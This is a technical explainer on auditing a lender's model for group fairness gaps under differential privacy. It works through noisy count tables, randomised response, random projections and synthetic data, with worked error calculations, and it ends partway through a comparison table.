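The difference arises because computing a gap requires dividing by the size of each group, which is itself private. A lender who adds noise after dividing has to add enough for the worst case, in which B has only two members. Adding noise to the counts before dividing takes less, because one person changes a count by one however large the group is. The auditor then divides that small error by 2,000. The noisy counts would also be useless if B really had two members, but the lender doesn't have to add extra noise for that case when B is large.

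Smooth sensitivity removes most of this penalty, but four noisy counts are still more accurate. Their 95th-percentile error is half that of Hamman and colleagues' method, even when that method uses Laplace noise and a small δ, and the counts need no δ.

The advantage of noisy counts over the smooth-sensitivity method grows when the team has many models to test. If it splits a total budget of ε = 1 equally among 100 models, two noisy counts per model give a median error of 3.6 points. That is poor, but the smooth-sensitivity method's median error is 1,070 points.

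Shoham and Ligett find the same pattern for ratios in small samples. Noisy counts beat the more elaborate methods at almost every ε they tried when δ was reasonably small. Smooth sensitivity did well when the denominator was small relative to the numerator, but only with δ equal to one over the number of people in a group, which is far too lax. They also considered adding noise to the logarithm of the ratio, whose sensitivity is only 2. But this noise stays the same size however many people are in the data, so a larger sample doesn't make the answer more accurate.

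### Adding true outcomes and more groups

Measuring the equal opportunity gap requires a table of counts by group, decision and true outcome, which has eight cells for two groups. Jagielski and colleagues add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count in this table. The auditor makes the usual calculation using only the cells for people who would repay. For the lender, these cells hold 3,500 accepted and 1,500 refused people in A, and 700 accepted and 300 refused in B. The noise gives the equal opportunity gap an error of 0.22 points, compared with a sampling error of 1.59 points. The noise error is about twice that of the demographic parity gap because the calculation uses 1,000 members of B instead of 2,000.

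With the finer table, the auditor has to add pairs of noisy cells to get the demographic parity gap, which raises the error in the gap from 0.10 to 0.15 points.

Jagielski and colleagues' purpose was to remove gaps as well as measure them. Their algorithm uses the noisy table to choose how often to overturn the model's acceptances and refusals in each group. It guarantees, with probability 1 − β, that the remaining gap exceeds the chosen target by no more than

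8 ln(4K/β)/(n_min × ε − 4 ln(4K/β))

where K is the number of groups and n_min is the number of people with the relevant true outcome in the smaller of the two groups compared. For the lender, with β = 0.05, this is 4.1 points. That is a worst-case limit, which explains why it is so much larger than the typical measurement error. The method also needs each applicant's group at the moment of decision, so a US consumer lender couldn't use it for race.

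Extra groups don't increase the noise in each cell, but they spread the same people over more cells. A holder interested in both race and sex also has to choose between two separate tables and one combined table. Suppose there are five racial categories, two sexes and a total budget of ε = 1. Two separate tables would get ε = 0.5 each, and the noise in every count would have a standard deviation of 5.7 people. In a combined table, the noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of 2.8. Counting accepted people of one race would require adding two cells, which raises the standard deviation to 4.0, and counting accepted women would require adding five, which raises it to 6.3. The combined table is therefore more accurate for race and slightly less accurate for sex, and it also shows gaps that affect specific combinations, such as women of one race.

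### Repairing impossible counts

Laplace noise turns whole-number counts into fractions and sometimes makes them negative. At ε = 1, a cell that contains one person becomes negative about 30% of the time. If the noisy count of a group's refusals is negative, the group's calculated acceptance rate can exceed 100%.

The auditor can round the counts and replace negative ones with zero, but replacing negatives introduces a bias. An empty cell is equally likely to get positive or negative noise, and removing only the negative noise leaves it with an average count of 1. If the auditor does this to twenty empty cells and then adds them up, the total will be about 20 instead of zero. It is better to add the raw noisy counts first, then round the total and replace it with zero if it is negative. The holder should therefore publish the raw counts, even if they look odd.

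A small denominator causes more trouble than a negative numerator. A noisy group size of 0.01 can produce an acceptance rate in the thousands. Shoham and Ligett raise any denominator below 1 to 1, because the average error would otherwise be undefined. A count of 10 with noise of scale 2 falls below 1 about once in 180 releases. They give a probability below one in 10,000 for this case, which fits noise of half that scale. The remaining bias is negligible once ε times the denominator is above 10, and for the lender's group B that product is 2,000.

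Noisy tables can also contradict one another. If the holder publishes one table by race and another by race and sex, the noisy figures for a racial group will differ between them. *Privacy, Accuracy, and Consistency Too* (Barak, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2007) addresses this problem for the tables that statistical agencies publish. Adjusting noisy numbers to satisfy a constraint that must hold often makes them more accurate as well as consistent. The correction with the known total of 4,900 acceptances is a small example.

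### Twelve tables a year

Releasing counts repeatedly is risky even when each count looks harmless. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who sees how many staff are receiving cancer treatment. If the count rises on the day someone joins, the employer can guess that the new employee is receiving treatment. Adding noise to each count hides the change, but the protection weakens as more counts are released.

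Suppose the lender retrains its model every month and the holder publishes a new table about the same 10,000 applicants, each time with ε = 1. Under basic composition, the total ε for the year is 12, far above the range of 0.01 to 1 that Harvard University's slides give as the typical recommendation. The noise in each affected cell has a standard deviation of 2.8 people, but someone who knows every other applicant's group can average the noise over twelve tables and reduce this to 0.8, which is low enough to begin to reveal the remaining applicant's group.

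Steinke proves that no total below 12 is possible if δ is zero. However, a loss of 12 is extremely unlikely. One applicant's group affects two cells in each table, so all 24 noise draws would have to fall on the side that reveals the applicant's group, which happens about once in 17 million years of such tables. The average loss is about 2.6, which is much lower but still uncomfortable. A loss of 2.6 would raise someone's estimate of the chance that an applicant is in B from 20% to about 76%.

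Tighter accounting exploits the rarity of the worst case by allowing a small δ. One common version, zero-concentrated differential privacy, tracks how the privacy loss is distributed instead of only its maximum. It gives each release a number ρ, and these numbers add up. The holder then converts the total back:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

This refinement doesn't automatically help. A Laplace table with ε = 1 has ρ = 0.5, so twelve tables together have ρ = 6, which converts to ε = 24 at δ = 0.000001, twice the simple sum of 12. The refinement works better if the holder uses Gaussian noise. With the same standard deviation of 2.8 people, each table has ρ = 0.125, and twelve tables convert to ε of about 10.6. For 52 weekly tables, ε is about 25, compared with a simple sum of 52. The refinement therefore helps little for a year of monthly audits and much more for frequent ones.

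The holder could instead fix the year's total at ε = 1 and give each table a twelfth of it. The error from noise then rises twelvefold to 1.24 points, almost equal to the sampling error, and the 5-point gap is 2.8 standard errors from zero instead of four. Gaussian noise with δ = 0.000001 would reduce the error from noise to 0.96 points. To enforce the limit, the holder can keep a running total and refuse any table that would push it over, as the Harvard slides describe.

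All of this assumes that the same people appear in every table. If each month's table covers only that month's new applicants, a person who applies once has a total privacy loss of 1 instead of 12. If each table covers all applicants to date, January's applicants appear in all twelve, so their loss is still 12.

### What the table fixes in advance

Before counting anyone, the holder has to choose one model, one population and one set of categories. If the lender later lowers its cut-off score, the developers can see who the newly accepted applicants are but not how many belong to B. The auditor can't use the table to study applicants under 30, or one branch, unless the holder included age or branch. The auditor can merge published categories by adding their counts, but can't split a category or introduce a true outcome that the holder left out.

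*Access Denied* therefore recommends that organisations consult independent researchers and others affected before deciding which statistics and groups to publish. It also recommends telling auditors the sample size and the privacy budget, which are needed to judge how far to trust the figures. According to the paper, even with good tables, auditors still need privileged access to individual records to find out why a gap exists.

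People can use a more detailed table to answer more questions, but each answer is based on fewer people. If the holder in the lender example also split the counts by ten branches and six age bands, the four cells would become 240. The 900 accepted members of B would average 15 per cell, and the noise in each cell would have a standard deviation of almost 3.

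## What if each person's attribute is randomised before anyone sees it?

The attribute holder has to know everyone's true group to build the noisy table. Randomised response avoids this because people can randomise their own labels before sharing them. The private sketch is the list of these labels, some of them false. Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965 for surveys on awkward subjects. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) gives the example of a question about illegal drug use, where respondents who randomise their answers can always deny that the recorded answer was true. It also cites a 2014 proof that, for attributes with two values, this method preserves as much information as any local method with the same ε.

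### Making the labels

With two groups, each person gets their true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the other label otherwise. At ε = 1, 73% of labels are true. A member of B is then e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be labelled B as a member of A is, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows.

In the lender's data, about 3,614 applicants would get the label B, although only 2,000 belong to B. About 1,462 of those labelled B are real members. Someone who sees the label B on an applicant can therefore infer a 40% chance that the applicant belongs to B, compared with 20% before seeing the label.

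With k groups, the probability of keeping the true label is e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), and each of the other labels has probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). For a given ε, more groups mean more false labels. With five racial categories and ε = 1, about 40% of the labels are true.

### Why the noisy gap is too small

Suppose the auditor takes the labels at face value. On average, the lender's figures would be:

| Label | People | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
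|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,386 | 3,166 | 49.6% |
| B | 3,614 | 1,734 | 48.0% |

The gap comes out at 1.6 points instead of 5. Most of the people labelled B are really in A, and they pull the rate for that label towards A's 50%. In general,

noisy gap = true gap × (2π − 1) × (s_A × s_B)/(t_A × t_B)

where π is the probability of keeping the true label, s_A and s_B are the groups' true shares of the applicants, and t_A and t_B are the shares of the two labels. For the lender this is 5 × 0.462 × 0.160/0.231 = 1.6.

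In *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) proved that randomised response never widens the largest gap between any two groups, however many groups there are. Their proof concerns the outcomes recorded in training data, but the same argument applies to a lender's decisions. An auditor who doesn't correct for the randomisation will therefore tend to understate disparities.

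### Undoing the shrinkage

The auditor knows the flip rate, τ = 27%, and can work backwards from it. If k of the 4,900 accepted applicants belong to B, the expected number labelled B is k(1 − τ) + (4,900 − k)τ. Solving for k gives

k = (number labelled B − 4,900τ)/(1 − 2τ) = (1,734 − 1,318)/0.462 ≈ 900

*Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* (2026) uses the same formula and notes that it is right on average for every dataset. For the 5,100 refused applicants, the formula gives 1,100 members of B, and the auditor can then compute the gap of 5 points in the usual way. With k groups, the auditor subtracts n/(e^ε + k − 1) from each group's count among n people and divides the result by (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + k − 1); all of these calculations are post-processing.

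The correction depends on knowing the flip rate. A holder who adds the noise deliberately can publish the rate, but labels may also be wrong because people misreport their group. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, estimate an unknown rate from people whose other features make their group certain. The share of those people whose noisy label is correct is the probability of keeping a true label. They warn that underestimating this probability is worse than overestimating it. The lender's figures show the same asymmetry. An auditor who assumed 70% instead of 73% would report a gap of 7.1 points, while one who assumed 76% would report 4.0.

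### What the noise costs

Dividing by 0.462 magnifies the noise as well as the gap. The corrected count of B's members among n people has a variance of

n × τ(1 − τ)/(1 − 2τ)²

which is 0.92n at ε = 1. The standard deviation is 67 people for the accepted members of B and 69 for the refused ones. Together these put an error of 3.0 points into the gap, compared with 0.1 for the noisy table. Adding the sampling error gives

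√(1.245² + 3.003²) ≈ 3.25

The 5-point gap is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the auditor can't rule out chance. Matching the precision of exact labels would take (3.25/1.245)² ≈ 6.8 times as many people, or about 68,000 applicants. The 10,000 noisy labels give about the same precision for this gap as exact labels for a random 1,500 of the same applicants.

The cost depends heavily on ε:

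| ε | True labels | Average uncorrected gap | Error added to the corrected gap | People needed, relative to exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.8 points | 6.2 points | 26 times |
| 1 | 73% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 88% | 3.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 95% | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 times |

The noise affects small groups most, because it comes from all 10,000 labels whatever the size of the group. The estimated size of B has a standard deviation of 96 people, and this would be the same if B had only 100 members.

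A larger sample doesn't reduce the relative penalty. Each new applicant brings another random draw, so the total noise in a count grows with the square root of the number of people. Once the auditor divides by the size of the group, the error falls with the square root of the sample, exactly as sampling error does, and the ratio between the two never changes. The noisy table's error falls faster, in proportion to the sample itself, because each cell gets only one draw. In percentage points, at ε = 1:

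| Applicants | Sampling error | Noise error, table | Noise error, randomised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.30 |

Holding records on a few servers instead of each person's device also avoids the penalty. The error bounds in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (2026) have a sampling term that falls as one over the square root of a group's size and a privacy term that falls as one over the size, as in the table.

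Another option is a trusted shuffler, an intermediary that passes on the labels in random order and without names. Each label is then hidden among the others, so it needs less noise. *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy* shows that, with a small δ, the flip rate can fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people. The expected number of false labels, and therefore the error in a count, then stays roughly constant as n grows. But the auditor can no longer match labels to decisions, so the lender would need separate shuffled batches for accepted and refused applicants, and new batches for every new model.

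### Testing and training a model with noisy labels

Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) proved in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* that if a model doesn't use the noisy label as an input, it has no gap between the true groups exactly when it has no gap between the groups given by the noisy labels. This holds for demographic parity and for equalised odds, which requires equal acceptance rates both among people whose true outcome was favourable and among those whose outcome was not.

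The correction estimates the true size of the gap but adds no evidence that a gap exists, so an auditor who only wants to know whether there is one can test the uncorrected labels. In the example, the uncorrected gap of 1.6 points has a standard error of 1.04, which puts it about 1.5 standard errors from zero, as the corrected gap is.

The result fails if the model uses the noisy label. Suppose the lender notices the 1.6-point gap and raises the acceptance rate of everyone labelled B by 1.6 points. People labelled A and people labelled B are now accepted at the same rate. But 73% of the people truly in B and 27% of those truly in A got the increase, so the true gap has only fallen from 5 points to 4.3.

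Mozannar and colleagues also bounded the error of the corrected estimate for equalised odds. With probability at least 1 − δ (here the chance that the bound fails, not the privacy parameter), and given a modest minimum sample, the error is at most

√(ln(16/δ)/(2n)) × 4C²/P², where C = (e^ε + k − 2)/(e^ε − 1)

and P is the share of people in the rarest combination of group and true outcome. The formula confirms that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample, but it is far too cautious for planning an audit. For the lender at ε = 1, where P is 0.1, a 95% guarantee of being within 5 points would take more than a billion applicants. A direct calculation like the one above gives the equal opportunity gap an added error of 4.1 points with just 10,000, provided the lender knows who would repay.

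Their method for training a fair model has two steps, each using half the data. The first trains a model that makes roughly equal errors across the noisy labels without taking those labels as input. The errors can still differ more between the true groups, so the second step adjusts the model's decisions. It sets a probability of acceptance for each combination of the model's decision and a person's noisy label, using the corrected estimates to equalise error rates between the true groups. This step needs a label for each new applicant, so it faces the same legal obstacle in US consumer lending as the method of Jagielski and colleagues.

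On the Adult income data, with sex as the protected attribute, the two-step model had smaller gaps than the first step alone at every ε tested, but was less accurate. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh later replaced the randomised response in this method with a mechanism that flips the two groups' labels at different rates, chosen to minimise the noisy gap. On a dataset of law students, the new mechanism gave smaller gaps at most values of ε with similar accuracy. On Adult, the results were mixed.

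That mechanism would be a poor choice for an audit. At ε = 1, it would keep 82% of the labels in the lender's group B but only 50% in group A. The uncorrected gap would shrink to 1.0 point, and the corrected gap would have 4.8 points of added error instead of 3.0.

Some people may refuse to give even a noisy label. Mozannar and colleagues consider volunteers who report their true group. They show that an equal opportunity gap computed from the volunteers alone is accurate in large samples if, among people with the same group and true outcome, willingness to report is unrelated to the decision. That condition may not hold at a lender, where rejected applicants have less reason to report their group.

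### Measuring gaps across millions of phones

*You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure* (Juarez and Korolova, 2022) applies randomised response to federated learning, in which phones train copies of a model on their owners' data and a central server averages the results. Google has used federated learning for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for Siri. Such a model may work worse for one group. For example, if a voice assistant mishears its wake word more often for one group, it will record more of that group's private speech. The server has no list of users' race or sex to check for this.

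Each phone scores the shared model on its owner's data, giving a value v between −1 and 1. The server wants the difference between two groups' average scores. The phone has to hide the score as well as the group, because when groups differ in their scores, the score is a clue to the group. The first of the paper's two mechanisms works as follows:

1. The phone randomises its owner's group label, with budget ε₁.
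2. If the label has flipped, the phone replaces the score with 0.
3. The phone turns the score into +1 with probability (1 + v)/2 and into −1 otherwise.
4. It applies randomised response to that sign, with budget ε₂, and sends the label and the sign.

Because of the second step, people with false labels add noise to the other group's average but don't bias it. The server adds up the signs for each label and divides by n × a × (2b − 1), where n is the true size of the group, a is the probability of keeping the label, and b is the probability of keeping the sign. The second mechanism replaces the last two steps with Laplace noise on the score.

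For two groups, these are the values of ε at which the first mechanism's error stays within a given limit with 99% probability:

| Participants | Within 10 points | Within 1 point | Within 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.86 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 million | 0.63 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 million | 0.23 | 1.86 | Impossible |
| 100 million | 0.08 | 0.63 | Impossible |
| 1 billion | 0.02 | 0.23 | 1.86 |

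Making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many people. In some cells, no ε meets the bound, because turning scores into signs adds its own randomness. Juarez and Korolova conclude that an error below one point is realistic from about 10 million participants, and below a tenth of a point from about a billion. Some products operate at about this scale. Apple reported half a billion active Siri devices in 2018, and Gboard passed a billion installs that year. The error rises steeply for groups that make up less than 1% of users.

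The table overstates the number of people needed because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution of errors and is therefore loose. In simulations with 10 million participants at ε = 1, the average error was 0.08 points, less than a tenth of the guaranteed limit. If the errors are roughly normal, as expected from a sum of so many independent draws, the same 99% assurance requires about one fifteenth as many participants. An app with 700,000 users could then achieve an error below one point.

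The first mechanism's privacy guarantee is weaker than claimed, because one step in its proof treats 2e^ε₂/(1 + e^ε₂) as at most 1, when it is at least 1. With both budgets set to 1, the true guarantee is ε = 1.38, and the table's 1.86 should be 2.41. Lowering ε₁ to 0.62 brings the true ε back to 1 and requires about a quarter more participants, so the conclusion about scale still holds.

The second mechanism has a more serious problem. At budgets below 2, its lowest-error version adds less noise to the scores of phones whose label flipped. A very large reported score then almost certainly comes with a true label, so no finite ε bounds the privacy loss. Adding equal noise to every score avoids this problem but produces larger errors.

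The server also has to know the true group sizes. Errors in these sizes seem to matter for the estimate itself, although Juarez and Korolova say that a misjudgement of up to 50% makes little difference. Take two equal groups that both have an average score of 0.8. A server that assumed a split of 55 to 45 would compute averages of 0.73 and 0.89, a gap of 0.16 where none exists. The server can estimate the sizes from the noisy labels. With 10 million participants and ε₁ = 1, the standard error would be less than 0.1% of each group's size.

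*Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2025) combines secure multiparty computation with differential privacy instead of using randomised response. Encryption can let phones add up their values before anyone adds noise, so they don't need a trusted centre and the noise can be as small as in the central model. But randomised response needs little computation or bandwidth and still works when phones drop out partway.

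### Labels that outlast the model

The main advantage of randomised labels is that an auditor can reuse them. When the lender retrains its model, the auditor matches the same 10,000 labels to the new decisions and repeats the correction, with no further privacy loss. The holder could instead publish two noisy counts for each model, splitting a total of ε = 1 equally among the models. These counts would be more accurate than the randomised labels if there were up to about 48 models, and less accurate if there were more. The phones' reports can't be reused this way, because each one includes a score for a particular model.

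Reuse is only safe if each person's label is drawn once and kept. If labels were redrawn for every audit, someone could average out the noise. After eleven draws at ε = 1, the most frequent label would be right for 95% of people.

Osoba and colleagues use randomised response at LinkedIn but decided against storing a table of randomised race labels, because it could lastingly associate members with labels that might be wrong.

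The other advantage is that no central party needs the true values, but this also makes it easier to cheat. *Vεrity* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues) warns that false reports distort locally private totals much more than ordinary ones. With two groups and ε = 1, a member of A who always sends the label B adds 1.6 people on average to the corrected count of B, while the same lie would add one person to a plain count. At ε = 0.1, it adds 10.5 to the corrected count.

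## Can one release serve audits that nobody has planned?

A count table can be used only for the questions its holder planned for. Suppose someone alleges in June that one of the lender's branches turns away members of B, but the table the holder published in January doesn't include branches. An auditor with randomised labels could look into the branch straight away, but at ε = 1 those labels add an error of 3 points to the lender's measured gap. Two other kinds of release can also be reused: a random projection, which compresses the attribute into a shorter list of numbers, and a synthetic dataset, which describes invented people who resemble the real ones.

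### Compressing the attribute

Start with two lists that have one entry per applicant. In the holder's list, s, members of B have a 1 and members of A have a 0. In the auditor's list, h, applicants whom the model accepted have a 1 and the rest have a 0. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives the number of accepted members of B:

s · h = s_1 × h_1 + s_2 × h_2 + … + s_10,000 × h_10,000 = 900

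A random projection lets the auditor estimate this number for any model without seeing s:

1. The holder draws a grid of random weights, with k rows and one column per applicant, and publishes it. Each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/k.
2. For each row, the holder adds up the weights of everyone in B. This turns 10,000 entries into k numbers.
3. The holder adds noise to the k numbers and publishes them.
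4. For each row, the auditor adds up the weights of everyone the model accepted, multiplies the total by the holder's number for that row, and sums the products.

On average the result is exactly 900. An applicant who is both in B and accepted contributes the squares of their own weights, which add up to about 1. Products of two different people's weights are as often negative as positive, so they tend to cancel, though not completely. Ryder, Karnin and Liberty (2019), in *Asymmetric Random Projections*, show that for normal weights the variance they leave behind is

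(|s|² × |h|² + (s · h)²)/k

Here |s|² is the sum of the squared entries of s, which equals the number of members of B, 2,000. Similarly, |h|² equals the number of acceptances, 4,900. With k = 1,000, the variance is (2,000 × 4,900 + 900²)/1,000 = 10,610, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 103 people for a true count of 900. This does not include any noise added for privacy.

### Adding the privacy noise

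*Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform* (Kenthapadi, Mironov and colleagues, 2012) first showed how to make such a projection private. In that paper, a company publishes a compressed list of each user's attributes so that a second company can estimate how similar any two users are. An audit instead compresses one attribute across many people. The privacy proof still applies because it covers a change to any single entry.

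Switching one applicant's group changes the published numbers by that applicant's column of weights, whose squares add up to about 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula of Kenthapadi and colleagues requires adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.9 to every number. The noise in the auditor's sum then has a standard deviation of 4.9 × √4,900, or about 340 people. *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections* (Li and Li, 2023) calibrates the noise exactly instead of using an upper bound, which would reduce this to about 260. Randomised labels at the same ε have an error of 67.

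More rows would reduce the 103 but not the 340. Li and Li show that projecting the data before adding noise can give perhaps a hundredth of the variance of adding noise to the raw data, but that gain comes from estimates in which both lists are noisy and the two sets of noise are multiplied together. In an audit, only the holder's list is noisy because the auditor already knows the decisions, so projecting only adds error.

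The noise must also fit the weights the holder actually drew. *Improved Differentially Private Euclidean Distance Approximation* (2022) points out that noise set for typical weights gives a person less protection than promised if that person's column happens to be unusually long. The holder can measure the longest column and scale the noise to it, or use weights of +1/√k and −1/√k, which make every column the same length. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* (2012) shows that a projection can be private without added noise if the data meet certain conditions. But the weights must then stay secret, and an auditor who doesn't have them can't project a model's decisions.

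A sparser grid gives much less error. In CountSketch, the holder randomly assigns each applicant to one of 1,000 buckets and gives them a random sign, +1 or −1. Each published number is the sum of the signs of the members of B in one bucket. Switching an applicant's group changes one bucket's sum by one, so Laplace noise of scale 1 is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 0. The privacy error in the count of 900 falls from 340 to 99. The compression error is about the same as before, which brings the total error to 143.

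The auditor can reduce the error further by subtracting the overall acceptance rate, 0.49, from every decision before projecting, which makes the entries smaller. The error is then 100 people, or about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the lender's gap of 5 points. Randomised labels allow the same audit with half the error.

A better compression method is unlikely to change this much, because by Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction theorem, no private release can give accurate counts for every conceivable model. *Improved Differentially Private Euclidean Distance Approximation* reports a similar limit for two parties who each hold a private list, and notes that randomised response already reaches it. The count table's errors are as small as a few people only because the table provides so few counts.

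### When a projection is worth having

The lender's projection is larger than the labels it compresses. Its 1,000 four-byte numbers take up 4 kilobytes, while 10,000 one-bit labels take up 1.25 kilobytes. Compression becomes useful with more people, since the labels for 100 million people would take up 12.5 megabytes. The compression error in the gap depends on the number of buckets, not the number of people. It is 4.4 points with 1,000 buckets and would be 1 point with about 20,000, which would take up only 80 kilobytes.

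Projections are also easy to combine. Two branches that use the same buckets and signs can add their sketches to get one for both, as *Improved Utility Analysis of Private CountSketch* (2022) notes. *Differentially Private Linear Sketches* (Zhao, Qiao and colleagues, 2022) adds the noise once, at the start, and then updates the sketch as records stream in. It uses the sketch to estimate how often each item occurs, which items are most common, and how values are distributed. A holder who published such a sketch before and after an update would need fresh noise for the second version. Otherwise anyone could subtract one version from the other to cancel the noise and see exactly what had changed.

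Another family of private sketches counts distinct people in data with repeats, such as the number of different visitors to a website. Dickens, Thaler and Ting (2022), in *Order-Invariant Cardinality Estimators Are Differentially Private*, show that many of these sketches need little or no extra noise. But an audit needs the number of people who are both in B and accepted, and a distinct count gives only the size of one set. Pagh (2020), in *Efficient Differentially Private F0 Linear Sketching*, describes a version that allows two sketches to be combined to estimate how many people are in either set. An auditor could subtract that total from the sum of the two set sizes to estimate the overlap, but any error in the total carries over. Here 6,000 applicants are in B or accepted or both, so a 2% error in that total changes the estimated overlap by 120 people.

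### Inventing the applicants instead

A synthetic dataset has the same columns as the original, such as group, decision, income and branch, but its rows describe people who don't exist. The auditor can run any query on it with ordinary software, but the accuracy of the results depends on which patterns the generator measured in the original data.

Two widely used generators, MST and AIM, select some small tables of counts, each covering one or a few columns, and add noise to them. They then fit a statistical model to the noisy tables and draw artificial records from it. MST takes a rough first look at the data and picks pairs of columns that link all the columns into a tree, so for 14 columns it measures 13 of the 91 possible pairs. AIM chooses its tables in rounds, using earlier results to decide where to use the rest of the privacy budget. According to *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy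 in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026), the two methods have won a NIST competition and supported a release of UK census data.

Ganev and colleagues also tested whether the privacy guarantee holds in practice. They trained 5,000 models on ten identical records and 5,000 on the same records plus one different record, then built an attack to tell the two sets of models apart. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee the software is built to meet limits any attack to about 59% correct guesses, and theirs came very close to that limit. So the software adds about as much noise as the guarantee requires. Their main test covered only single-column tables, with table selection switched off.

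Synthetic data is unreliable for tables that the generator didn't measure. Suppose the branch that someone complained about in June had 1,000 applicants, and the lender accepted 400 of the 800 from A but only 40 of the 200 from B. B's acceptance rate there is 20%, compared with 45% across all branches. A generator that measured groups against decisions, and groups against branches, but not all three together, would produce records in which B's rate is about 45% in every branch. The auditor would miss the disparity and have no reason to doubt the result.

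Randomised labels at ε = 1 would give an estimate of 20% for B's rate in that branch, give or take 8 points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 45%. The projection would be off by about 42 people on a count of 40. Both estimates are imprecise, but the auditor can calculate how imprecise. To do the same with synthetic data, the auditor would have to know which tables the generator measured, so the holder should publish that list too.

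### P2NIA

*P2NIA* proposes synthetic data for outside auditors, who have a problem even without privacy constraints. They usually test a model with made-up profiles, without knowing what the platform's real users are like. The paper calls the resulting error population bias and proves that it can be as large as the mismatch between the profiles and the real users. The proof uses a model that treats ordinary users fairly but judges one unusual type of person purely by group. If that type makes up 5% of the auditor's profiles but none of the platform's users, the auditor will report a gap of 5 points when the real gap is zero.

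The theorem shows only that such a case exists, so the paper adds an experiment on Folktables, a collection of US census survey data. The experiment uses a model trained on Californians to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and measures the gap between men and women using people from other states. The true gap was 1 point, and the average error was about 13 points. The paper says the auditor would have reached the wrong verdict with data from six of the states, including Utah and Nebraska. It interprets the 80% rule as allowing a gap of 20 points, but the rule actually requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. If the higher rate is 50%, as it is at the lender, the rule allows a gap of only 10 points, so the auditor might have reached the wrong verdict with data from more states.

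The remedy is for the platform to supply the records, in six steps:

1. The auditor tells the platform how many records it wants and which protected attribute it is interested in.
2. The platform runs its model on part of its own data, so that each record has a person's features, true outcome and decision.
3. The platform chooses a privacy method. It can randomise the records or train a generator on them.
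4. It produces the number of records the auditor asked for.
5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the gaps from them.

The auditor never queries the model or sees an original record. For the randomised version, the platform applies randomised response to each column separately. For the synthetic version, it uses MST or AIM, configured to preserve the relationships among the protected attribute, true outcome and decision, as well as those within 12 other randomly chosen pairs of columns.

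The experiments used 32,561 people from the Adult income data and 378,816 Californians from Folktables, with gender as the protected attribute. A fifth of each dataset went into the release and the rest trained the model. The baseline was an auditor who picks every feature of every profile uniformly at random. This is a weak baseline, because many of those profiles would be very rare among real people, and a real auditor could at least start from census data. *Beyond Internal Data* similarly combines separate datasets, and found that fairness figures from its synthetic records closely matched those from real ones. But census data describes residents, not a particular lender's applicants.

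For the demographic parity gap, *P2NIA* tried values of ε from 0.001 to 10, with 5,000 records. On Adult, every version beat the uniform auditor at every ε, and the errors grew as ε shrank. On Folktables, MST and AIM gave unstable results at intermediate values, while the randomised records improved more slowly but more predictably. The main comparison across metrics used ε = 10:

| Metric | MST and AIM | Randomised records |
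|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | Much smaller error than the uniform auditor | Similar or smaller error |
| Equal opportunity gap | Much smaller error | Similar or smaller error |
| Equalised odds (the larger of its two gaps) | Much smaller error | Similar or smaller error |

*P2NIA* charts these errors without giving exact values, on axes that run to 20 points for Adult and 5 for Folktables. It also includes charts for ε = 1 and for a second type of model, and draws the same conclusions from them.

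An ε of 10 is very weak protection. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that an applicant is in B could become 99.98% sure. The result for randomised records is odd, because with ε = 10 for each column, only one gender label in 22,000 would be false and the corrected gaps should have been almost exact. Perhaps the software shared the 10 among Adult's 14 columns, which would leave only 67% of the gender labels true. If each column did get 10, one person's privacy losses add up to 140.

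*P2NIA* only partly supports unplanned audits. The three gaps are estimated well because the platform set the generator to preserve the specific tables behind them, and an eight-cell count table would give the same three gaps with less noise. If a generator splits its budget equally among 16 tables and uses Gaussian noise, the noise in each is four times what it would be for one table alone. The extra tables let the auditor examine other patterns, but Adult has 91 pairs of columns and the platform preserved about 15. The decisions in the records also come from one model, so auditing a retrained model requires a new release and more of the privacy budget. Drawing more records about the same model uses no more of the budget because it is post-processing, but those records can't be more accurate than the noisy tables behind them.

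### Which patterns survive

The table below compares the four releases. Its figures use the lender's data and ε = 1, and the projection has 1,000 buckets. Calibration means that people with the same score repay at about the same rate in both groups. For example, if the model gives applicants a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them should repay whether they are in A or B. Comparisons between individuals test whether two similar applicants from different groups got different decisions.

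| Pattern | Count table | Randomised labels | Projection | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | Yes. Adding cells gives the size of B to within about 4 people | Yes. The known flip rate allows a correction, with an error of 96 people | Roughly. All 10,000 applicants add noise, so the error is about 210 people | Yes. MST and AIM measure every single column |
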